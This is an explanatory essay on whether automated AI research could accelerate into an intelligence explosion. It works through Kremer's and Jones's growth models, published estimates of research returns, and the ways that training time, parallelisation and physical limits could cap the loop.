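If the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. Kremer's estimates follow this pattern until the 1960s. Each growth rate in the table is the yearly average from that date to the next one in his data.

| Year | Population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
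| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

The oldest figures are rough because they rest on archaeology, but Kremer found the same relationship using only the data after 200 BC. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change.

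Taken literally, the equation gives an infinite population on a specific date. Kremer recounts that three electrical engineers calculated the date in 1960, presumably as a joke, and got Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the prediction failed because births stopped rising with output. People can only have children so fast, so incomes began to rise once technology was improving quickly enough. Richer parents then had fewer children, partly because their time had become more valuable and partly because they spent more on each child's education. Technology kept improving, but the number of inventors no longer grew to match.

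AI could restore that link, with chips in place of land and copies of AI systems in place of people. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, much as better farming let the same fields feed more people. In a standard theory of economic growth, progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that recent models of AI self-improvement add this link between efficiency and the number of copies to the theory, so that progress can accelerate. This can happen even if further progress becomes harder. In a version of Kremer's model where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth still speeds up, only less sharply.

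The comparison has limits. A farmer could have an idea without using up any land, but AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for running the AI systems. Progress could also slow if AI companies found it more profitable to use their chips for serving customers than for research, much as smaller families slowed population growth. Ord expects any curve that heads towards infinity to stop matching reality before it gets there, but notes that it may first fit well over a very large range. Kremer's equation fit well for about a million years.

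### Tools that help to build better tools

Chip engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing a runaway. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed measuring the strength of this loop by imagining that the engineers had much better or much worse computers and asking how much their progress would change. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling a chip's performance, which took them 18 months, would take perhaps 19 with computers from ten years earlier and 17 with computers from ten years later. If the engineers ran on their own chips, like the designers in Chalmers's thought experiment, chips 64 times as fast would make their progress 64 times as fast.

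A commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip on a computer from 1998, because engineers have to simulate the design before they manufacture it. Yudkowsky thought that a cluster of old machines would be enough, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. Even if the commenter was right, more computing power might not speed up chip design much, just as a carpenter needs a saw but would hardly work faster with a second one.

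Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better computer tools, and in 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about why the group did not get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson says useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky says the tools made the team only slightly better at inventing more tools. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest the loop of tools helping to build better tools was weak because people still did most of the work.

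If computers did half of a project instantly, the project would still take at least half as long as before, because people would have to do the rest. This limit loosens as AI takes over more of the work, and disappears once AI does all of it. Other limits would remain, such as slow experiments and problems that keep getting harder.

### The "self" in self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" hides what is being improved. Salvaggio argues that every such loop replaces human judgement with an automated signal, such as whether a program passes its tests. AI systems have improved rapidly at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but this does not mean they are improving at choosing which questions to study or noticing that an approach has failed. Salvaggio compares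 a closed loop to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker, which soon produces a howl. Many copies of one model would likewise converge on the same ideas unless something brought in variety.

The objection is weak as a point about words, since Ord, for example, uses the term even when an AI system builds an entirely new system instead of altering itself. Salvaggio's point about signals is stronger. A howling loudspeaker is a self-reinforcing loop, but it amplifies useless noise. AI systems could similarly keep getting better at passing tests without getting much better at research.

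How much this matters depends on the quality of the signal. MIRI gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and surpassed all human players after three days. Its own play was its only source of variety, but the rules of Go reliably determined who had won. AI research has some signals of this kind, such as how fast a program runs, but no rule can determine whether a new research direction is worth years of work. AI research does differ from a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, because experiments bring in new information from outside the model.

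### Why examples can't settle the odds

One reader of Yudkowsky's parable *Surprised by Brains* called it a brilliant argument for possibility that had no bearing on probability. Yudkowsky had already agreed that it proved nothing. He wanted readers to see how absurd human intelligence would have sounded before it existed, so that they would not dismiss an intelligence explosion just because it sounded absurd.

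The other examples also show only that a trend held over a limited range, which doesn't guarantee that it will continue. Chalmers observed that Alan Turing was somewhat more able than the average person but could design something vastly more important, the computer. Thorstad replies, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, that this shows at most that design ability kept pace with intelligence at one point, whereas Chalmers's argument depends on this continuing at every higher level of intelligence. Similarly, a million years of accelerating population growth did not guarantee that the acceleration would continue after 1960, and decades of steady progress in chips can't guarantee that AI research will progress steadily once people no longer do most of it.

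The examples are an even weaker guide to speed. The time needed to raise children limited population growth, and the time needed to design and manufacture chips limited how fast they could improve. AI systems don't need years to grow up, and improving their software doesn't require new factories, but training and experiments still take time. The examples don't show how much that time could shrink.

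## When better AI speeds up progress faster than problems get harder

Each new generation of AI systems adds to the research labour that will produce the next one, but it also uses up some of the easier improvements. Progress speeds up if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, and otherwise slows down. The theory of economic growth behind recent models of recursive self-improvement expresses this balance as one number, the returns to research effort (r), and predicts that progress will speed up when r is above 1. Estimates of r from past progress fall on both sides of that threshold.

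### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. In the version for AI, A is software efficiency, so if A doubles, developers get the same result with half the compute. L is research labour. The equation is

increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The constant δ only sets the overall speed. The exponents λ and β determine how progress responds as L and A grow.

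λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually they achieve less than that, because some of them duplicate each other's work and all of them have more colleagues to coordinate with. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its effect clearer, because the left side becomes a percentage growth rate:

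growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β.

If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves its software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the team's growth rate by 29%. A team that took six months for one doubling would take eight and a half months for the next and a year for the one after that. If λ is 0.6, the team would need 78% more researchers after every doubling to keep up its original pace.

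### When AI does all the research

Now suppose that AI systems supply all the research labour and the developer's compute, C, stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Everything on the right is constant except A, so as A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort are defined as r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

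In the example above, r is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The team needed 78% more labour after each doubling of efficiency to keep up its pace, but with an AI workforce, each doubling provides 100% more labour. Each doubling therefore takes about 93% as long as the last. The table compares this case with two others in which λ is also 0.6. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| β | r | Extra labour needed after each doubling | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
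|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.9 | 45% | 82% | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 78% | 93% | 3.7 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 138% | 111% | 8.3 years |

If r were exactly 1, every doubling would take six months, so the same ten doublings would take five years. Progress is slower when r is below 1, but it can still be fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which software is already doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. With an r of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the following year.

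When r is above 1, the equation has A reaching infinity at a finite date. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into seven and a half years. This result depends partly on the equation's form. Ord shows that if the growth rate rose with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, growth would still be faster than exponential, but A would never reach infinity at a finite date. An r above 1 is therefore better read as a condition for acceleration than as a forecast of infinite progress.

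Ord also uses the letter r differently, for 1+λ−β, the exponent on A before both sides of the equation are divided by A. This exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but the values differ. In the example where λ/β is 1.2, Ord's r is 1.1.

The derivation treats better AI as more AI. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also make the AI researchers smarter. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to smarter systems by assuming that if training becomes twice as efficient, the resulting systems are worth twice as many researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

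### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because problems get harder for human researchers too. When efficiency and research labour both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. For example, if efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. It found that many fields need ever more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. In the United States, research effort grew by about 5.2% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by 1.4% a year. Bloom's team estimated r at about 0.3. If r were that low for AI software and λ were 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.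 After a doubling that took six months, the next would take about two years and the one after that about nine.

Bloom's team found that by 2014, keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about twenty times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so r was about 5. Ideas got harder to find in both the economy as a whole and the chip industry, but automated research would quickly slow down with an r of 0.3 and accelerate sharply with an r of 5. Chan and colleagues add that such studies measure research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so the r for labour alone would be lower.

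In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found problems with the method itself. When they reanalysed the American data, they found only weak statistical evidence that research effort had affected productivity. They also estimated r for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers publish detailed records. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran per day, and derived efficiency from the program's playing strength. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's equation to the whole history, they got an r of only about 0.8.

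The simple method overestimated r because it works only once growth is steady. According to the fitted equation, a 23% annual increase in testing would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and Stockfish had been improving much faster than that. AI research may not have reached steady growth either, since few of its trends have lasted long.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over the whole period, and used the number of people publishing papers as their measure of research effort. Forethought lists the resulting central estimates:

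| Software | Efficiency doubled about every | r |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources | 6 years | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error | 11 months | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 |

Fast progress does not imply a high r. Logic solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but they have a higher r because their progress was faster relative to the growth in research effort. The estimates are also very uncertain. For computer vision, r ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th.

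In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Using published papers as the measure of research effort, they obtained central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest central value, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields extended well below 1.

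Ho and Whitfill's result for language models changed considerably when they measured research effort by OpenAI's own staff and compute. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model training became about three times as efficient each year. Compute accounts for roughly two-thirds of the company's research costs, and weighting the growth rates by cost share gives an r just below 1.

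The difference between 1.9 and 1 depends mainly on whose work is counted. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities and other companies, so the growth of one company's budget is a poor measure of the effort behind its progress. Counting only papers on language is also too narrow. For example, modern language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, and this idea owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader measure would probably grow more slowly and so give a higher r.

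The value of r depends just as much on how progress is measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes its version of r about 1. It also lists estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when every part of the development process is included. If research inputs triple each year, those two figures imply r values of about 0.4 and 2.1.

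The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs while working, but existing estimates of r for AI measure the compute needed for training. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research affects both in the same way. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, so their values of r could be too low. They could also be too high, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period and some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from extra chips.

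Forethought's best guess is that r lies between 1 and 4 while compute grows, and between 0.5 and 2 if compute stays fixed. The higher range includes generous allowances for gains that the data omit, and each of these gains could double r. Without those allowances, the evidence from published papers still favours an r somewhat above 1, but OpenAI's figures do not. Scarce compute for experiments could reduce all of these values.

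### A tenfold acceleration in 18 months

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from Ho and Whitfill to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They averaged the central values for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate then rises with A^0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For progress to become ten times faster, efficiency has to increase about 370-fold, which is about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, the tenfold speedup takes about 17 months. Progress that took a year at the old pace would then take five weeks.

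The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that λ and β stay constant, and that compute, data and the length of training runs don't hold progress back. Starting at today's pace is cautious, because progress would probably jump as soon as millions of AI researchers replaced thousands of people. Forethought suggests that software might then double every month or two.

The weakest part is the value of λ, 1.40, which implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. λ is supposed to account for duplicated effort, which would make progress less than twice as fast, and in Ord's account of the equation it is at most 1. Erdil and colleagues explain that estimates of λ can go wrong because, when research effort and efficiency both grow smoothly, the data can determine the ratio of λ to β quite well but not their separate values.

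How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone does not determine it. If r stays at Chan and colleagues' average of about 1.4 but λ is 1, progress takes almost two years to become ten times faster, instead of 17 months. If λ is 0.6, it takes about three years. If r is also reduced to 1.2, it takes five years, and efficiency has to improve ten-billion-fold in that time. The claim that progress would accelerate is therefore more secure than the claim that it would become ten times faster within 18 months.

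### Loops with several links

Jones's equation has only one route from better software to more research, and it applies when AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general rule that also covers AI systems that do only part of the research. It uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each route by which better software leads to further improvements, then add the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs.

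In the fully automated version of Jones's equation, software efficiency affects its own improvement in two ways. It changes the difficulty of the next improvement, with an elasticity of 1−β. It also proportionally increases the AI workforce, which speeds up research with an elasticity of λ. The two elasticities add up to Ord's exponent, 1−β+λ, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

While people still do some of the research, the rule can be rewritten as a product of three factors that has to exceed 1: how much research effort responds to more capable AI, how much AI capability responds to more efficient software, and r. Suppose r is 1.4 and software that is 1% more efficient makes AI 1% more capable, but this adds only 0.5% to research effort because people still do much of the work. The product is 0.7, so the loop can't accelerate by itself even though r is above 1. If further automation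 raised the 0.5 to 1, the product would be 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues think the product was probably still below 1 in 2026.

The rule also helps with Chalmers's problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. If researchers switch to a scale on which the same improvement in AI counts as twice as large, capability responds twice as strongly to software, but research effort responds half as strongly to capability, so the product of the two responses stays the same. Researchers still need sound measures of research effort and software efficiency, but they don't have to agree on how to measure intelligence.

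Elasticities can change as AI improves, which could make an acceleration temporary. If AI systems can improve only some of the processes that use compute in training, the others eventually limit the gain. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI research accelerates, then slows until AI systems learn to improve the parts holding it back.

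Other feedback loops could add to this one. Better AI earns money, for example, which buys more chips and data for the next generation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such economic loops with loops between different fields of research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could do so. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere led to singular growth within six years.

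### Crossing the threshold together

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar threshold from a different model. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number, χa/σ, that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Here, a is the potential gain in research productivity from better AI, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ is how quickly problems get harder. Small improvements lead to larger ones if the reproduction number is above 1. If all three quantities stay constant and improvements take effect immediately, the model reduces to Jones's equation with AI doing the research, and the reproduction number equals r.

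Including χ shows how a company could cross the threshold without better AI. Suppose a/σ is 1.5, but 40% of the potential gain is lost because human reviewers can't keep up with the code AI writes. The reproduction number is then 0.9. If the company reorganised its reviews and lost only 30%, the number would rise to 1.05, even though people still did the reviews.

A brief period above the threshold can also have lasting effects. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number rises only about 6% above 1 before growing difficulty brings it back down, but AI reaches an illustrative human level after 13 years instead of 24. In another, the number never reaches 1, but feedback still gets AI to that level almost three years sooner. Burtsev chose the values to show how the model behaves and did not estimate them from data, so these dates are not forecasts.

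The model's most distinctive result is that laboratories that share their improvements can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. If each improvement in either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements in the same laboratory, both are below the threshold on their own. But if each improvement also leads to 0.4 improvements in the other laboratory, because researchers publish their methods or sell access to their models, the total is 1.1 and improvements multiply across the pair.

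Burtsev compares a group of secretive laboratories with an open network of laboratories that are each below the threshold on their own. The open network puts 20% less effort into research but gets from human-level AI to the next illustrative level in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the secretive group. The size of the difference depends on the chosen numbers, but the conclusion that sharing speeds up progress does not. An estimate of r for one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry. This is another reason to be wary of the estimate of r just below 1 based on OpenAI's staff and compute, since OpenAI both uses and contributes to other people's research.

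### Thorstad's objections from diminishing returns

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion largely because of diminishing returns. In one argument, Thorstad draws on Bloom and colleagues' finding that good ideas become harder to find, and reasons that self-improvement should slow down if each improvement in AI takes more research than the last. Thorstad also holds that predicting such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence.

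Defenders can accept that ideas get harder to find, since β already represents this. Acceleration depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress in chips became much harder while r stayed far above 1. But this does not establish that AI software has such a high r. Estimates fall on both sides of 1, so Thorstad's demand for better evidence is reasonable, even if the claim that growing difficulty would prevent an acceleration is too strong.

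Another objection is that rapid growth would have to continue through many generations, and returns could fall at any point. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually drop below 1, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of compute can do. Forethought replies that there is no particular reason for this limit to lie just above human ability. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth able to do science, and some people are much better at it than others. AI systems also use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

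How much more efficient software must become to produce a given acceleration depends on λ and β. With Chan and colleagues' values, it must become about 370 times as efficient for progress to speed up tenfold. An improvement of that size has a precedent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. However, researchers achieved this while compute was growing rapidly, and Forethought acknowledges that they may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale. If r is 1.2 and λ is 0.6, the required gain is a factor of ten billion, far larger than any on record, which makes Thorstad's objection much stronger.

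Thorstad also argues that exponential gains in computing have often brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability behaved the same way, so that the effective workforce grew only with the logarithm of software efficiency, growing difficulty would eventually outweigh the gains from smarter AI, however small β was. Ho and Whitfill allow for a less extreme possibility, in which the workforce grows as A^c. The condition for acceleration then becomes c × r > 1. If r is 1.4, c must be above about 0.7, so progress could still accelerate if the effective workforce grew somewhat less than proportionally with efficiency.

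Software efficiency can increase the number of AI systems doing research even if it does not make them any smarter. If efficiency doubles, twice as many copies can run on the same chips, regardless of how performance responds to computing power. But the argument for a self-reinforcing loop then depends on whether so many copies could work together productively.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that adding AI researchers could speed up progress without limit. In Jones's equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell observes that no number of engineers could double a real factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design changes, test them and then build on the results. AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, which is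 difficult for copies of one model. Similarly, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell therefore extends the model to include the ability to divide up and coordinate research. If this ability grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, r still determines the outcome. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than software efficiency, progress still explodes, though later. If it improves just enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An explosion through software alone still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough.

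Hardly anyone has measured how quickly this ability improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work would show how many researchers can usefully work on the task at once. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can grow.

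## How long one turn of the loop takes

Jones's equation treats progress as smooth, so every small gain in software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, AI improves in steps, because researchers collect improvements and build them into a new system before using it for the next round of research. When r is above 1, AI in Jones's equation reaches infinite ability at a finite date. Ord proves that this can't happen with progress in steps unless the generation time (the length of one turn) keeps shrinking towards zero.

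Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also builds in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. People often can't hear such short steps, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. A smooth curve describes AI research less well, because its steps can last months.

### A loop that doubles ability each turn

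Suppose each turn doubles AI's ability and the first takes three months. If every later turn also takes three months, ability doubles four times a year, or rises sixteenfold, which is ordinary exponential growth.

If each turn still takes three months, larger gains can't make ability infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first turn doubles ability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, ability is about 33,000 times its starting level, and its doubling time has fallen from three months to less than two weeks. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would shrink towards zero. But only eight turns fit into two years, and eight finite gains can't produce an infinite result. A smooth equation can't represent this limit because it has a doubling time but no generation time.

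The outcome changes if the turns get shorter. Suppose each turn again doubles ability but takes 10% less time than the one before, so the turns last 3 months, 2.7 months, 2.43 months and so on. Infinitely many turns then fit into 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 months, and ability reaches infinity at the end of that time.

A real turn cannot be arbitrarily short, so suppose each one takes at least a week. Turns shrink to that length after about 28 months and 25 doublings. From then on, ability doubles every week, so growth is exponential again, at a constant rate much faster than at the start. The table shows ability as a multiple of its starting level.

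| Time | Every turn takes 3 months | Each turn is 10% shorter | Each turn is 10% shorter, down to one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 months | 256 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 30 months | 1,024 | infinite | 17 billion |
| 36 months | 4,096 | – | about a billion billion |

After a year, all three loops have completed four turns and reached the same level of ability. But timing the turns would already show that two of the loops have cut theirs from three months to a little over two.

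### Ord's theorem

Ord's theorem gives the condition for singular growth in a loop that moves in steps. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if all the turns together take a finite time and their gains add up to infinity.

If the turn lengths add up to an infinite time, only finitely many turns can finish before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount of ability, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability can never rise above a certain level, however many turns there are. But if the turn lengths add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite total, infinitely many turns finish before a certain date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

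Ability reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total and the gains in ability add up without limit. Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the turns last 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so ability doesn't reach infinity in finite time even if every turn multiplies it by a trillion. If the nth turn instead lasts 3 months divided by n^1.01, the turns shrink only slightly faster, but their total length is finite, at about 25 years. Ability then reaches infinity within that time even if the nth turn adds only 1/n as much as the first.

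Singular growth is not necessarily fast. In that last example, the total gain in ability three months before it reaches infinity is still less than 500 times the gain from the first turn. If each turn doubles ability, the loop with turns of 3, 3/2, 3/3 months and so on completes more than 1,600 turns in two years, while the loop with turns that shorten by 10% completes 15. Only the second loop is singular, yet it doesn't overtake the first until the last instant before month 30. The theorem is therefore a good reason to reject forecasts of infinite progress, but a poor guide to how fast AI might improve before it meets a limit.

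### Turns that last seconds and turns that last decades

AI research contains many loops, and one turn can take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the tools and instructions around the model, in seconds. Fine-tuning an existing model can take days. Training a new leading model from scratch can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Forethought estimates that a better chip design takes many months to bring benefits, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then make a useful number of chips. The longest turn on Ord's list, developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the finest circuits), takes decades.

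Chip factories take years to build. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) found that about 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting permits and planning. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, reports that a company built a very large factory in Taiwan in about 20 months. It puts the usual time at 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States, though the American figure includes permits and design. Some of the delay therefore comes from regulation and building practice and could shrink without advances in robotics, but even the fastest of these factories took well over a year.

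The fastest loops are also the narrowest in scope. Ord argues that an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements, because the underlying model stays the same. Forethought expects developers to pursue the improvements with the shortest delays first, then move to slower ones when those run out. The typical turn could therefore get longer as AI improves, unless developers speed up the slower loops enough to compensate.

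So far, some important turns have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. For hardware, the best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing power adds about a year to the time needed to prepare it.

### How developers could shorten training

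Training runs are unlikely to keep getting longer. A developer who starts a run commits to the methods available at the time, and later runs can use better ones. Epoch AI calculates that at recent rates of progress, a run of more than about nine months would produce a worse model than a shorter run that started later and finished on the same date. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the pace of progress, so if software improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month.

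Developers could avoid retraining for a while by repeatedly improving the same model in post-training, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. When developers do retrain, they could use some of their efficiency gains to save time. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

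Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, developers need a sixth doubling to halve the length of training as well, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

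The delay matters more if acceleration is rapid. With the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues used, progress becomes twice as fast after about two and a half doublings, so requiring one more would make reaching that speed take about 40% longer. Their estimate of a tenfold speedup in 17 months doesn't include this delay.

Retraining slows the loop more if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought modelled a developer whose latest run had taken 100 days and whose software was already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Modelled progress reached infinity in about five months without retraining and 16 months with it. When the initial run lasted 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time instead of tripling it. The equations are smooth and set no minimum turn length, so the dates for infinity are useful only for comparing progress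 with and without retraining.

### Work that has to happen in order

A developer can train a model faster by splitting the calculation among more chips. But each adjustment to the network's weights depends on the previous one, so part of the work has to happen in order. If this part would take 5% of a 90-day run, the run would take at least four and a half days, however many chips were used. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems, such as predicting how certain physical systems will behave, also need a long chain of steps that extra parallel computing can't replace.

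This is one of two reasons Trammell thinks AI research can't be split among ever more workers. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Researchers also can't avoid a long series of experiments by trying everything at once. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

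Trammell's other reason is that so many researchers are hard to coordinate. Copies of an AI system have some advantages over people because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. Developers could also train copies to think differently from one another.

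According to Trammell, progress in the past was usually limited more by a shortage of researchers than by an inability to divide up their work. If so, historical data may not show how many AI researchers would be too many. AI research could accelerate greatly before reaching that limit.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new ideas come one after another and that adding AI agents does not produce them any faster. This is probably too strong, because more agents can explore more directions at once and are more likely to find the right one. The paper does allow that faster thinking could speed up progress. An AI system that thought a hundred times faster than a person could fit a year of successive ideas into a few days.

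### Speed and intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that a rapid rise in computing resources, which he calls a speed explosion, isn't necessarily an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software people who live in a simulated world. If a faster computer speeds up both the people and their surroundings, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. An outside observer sees them do everything sooner, but their decisions are no better than before.

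If only the thinker speeds up, it has more time to consider each piece of information and should make better decisions. But it also receives less information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that thinking can extract only so much from a fixed amount of evidence. An AI researcher who thinks a hundred times faster would be in this position, because an experiment that takes a day would feel like a wait of more than three months.

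If AI systems did everything human researchers would have done, but ten times faster, a decade of AI progress would take a year. Ord points out that this would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even if progress didn't accelerate any further.

### Four phases

Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time, because some part of every loop takes time that nobody can remove. If each turn also improves AI by a constant percentage, progress passes through four phases:

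1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and turns get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Turns reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, now at machine speed.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The loop with a one-week minimum goes through the second and third of these phases. In the third phase, once turns have stopped getting shorter, ability would rise in a straight line if each turn added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage.

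The limit on AI progress might be that of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. But Ord lists several lower limits that AI might reach first. Neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms, and silicon chips far short of the best possible computers. Training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. The first self-improving system may also have flaws that stop its successors well before any of these limits. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels of ability.

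Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. The estimate assumes that training the first AI system to match the best human experts takes about 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses while learning. Matching human learning would therefore make software 100,000 times more efficient, and Forethought guesses that it could then become ten million times more efficient than the human brain. Better chip technology could provide a further million-fold gain, and making more chips, powered by energy captured on Earth, could provide another 100,000-fold gain. All these figures are very uncertain.

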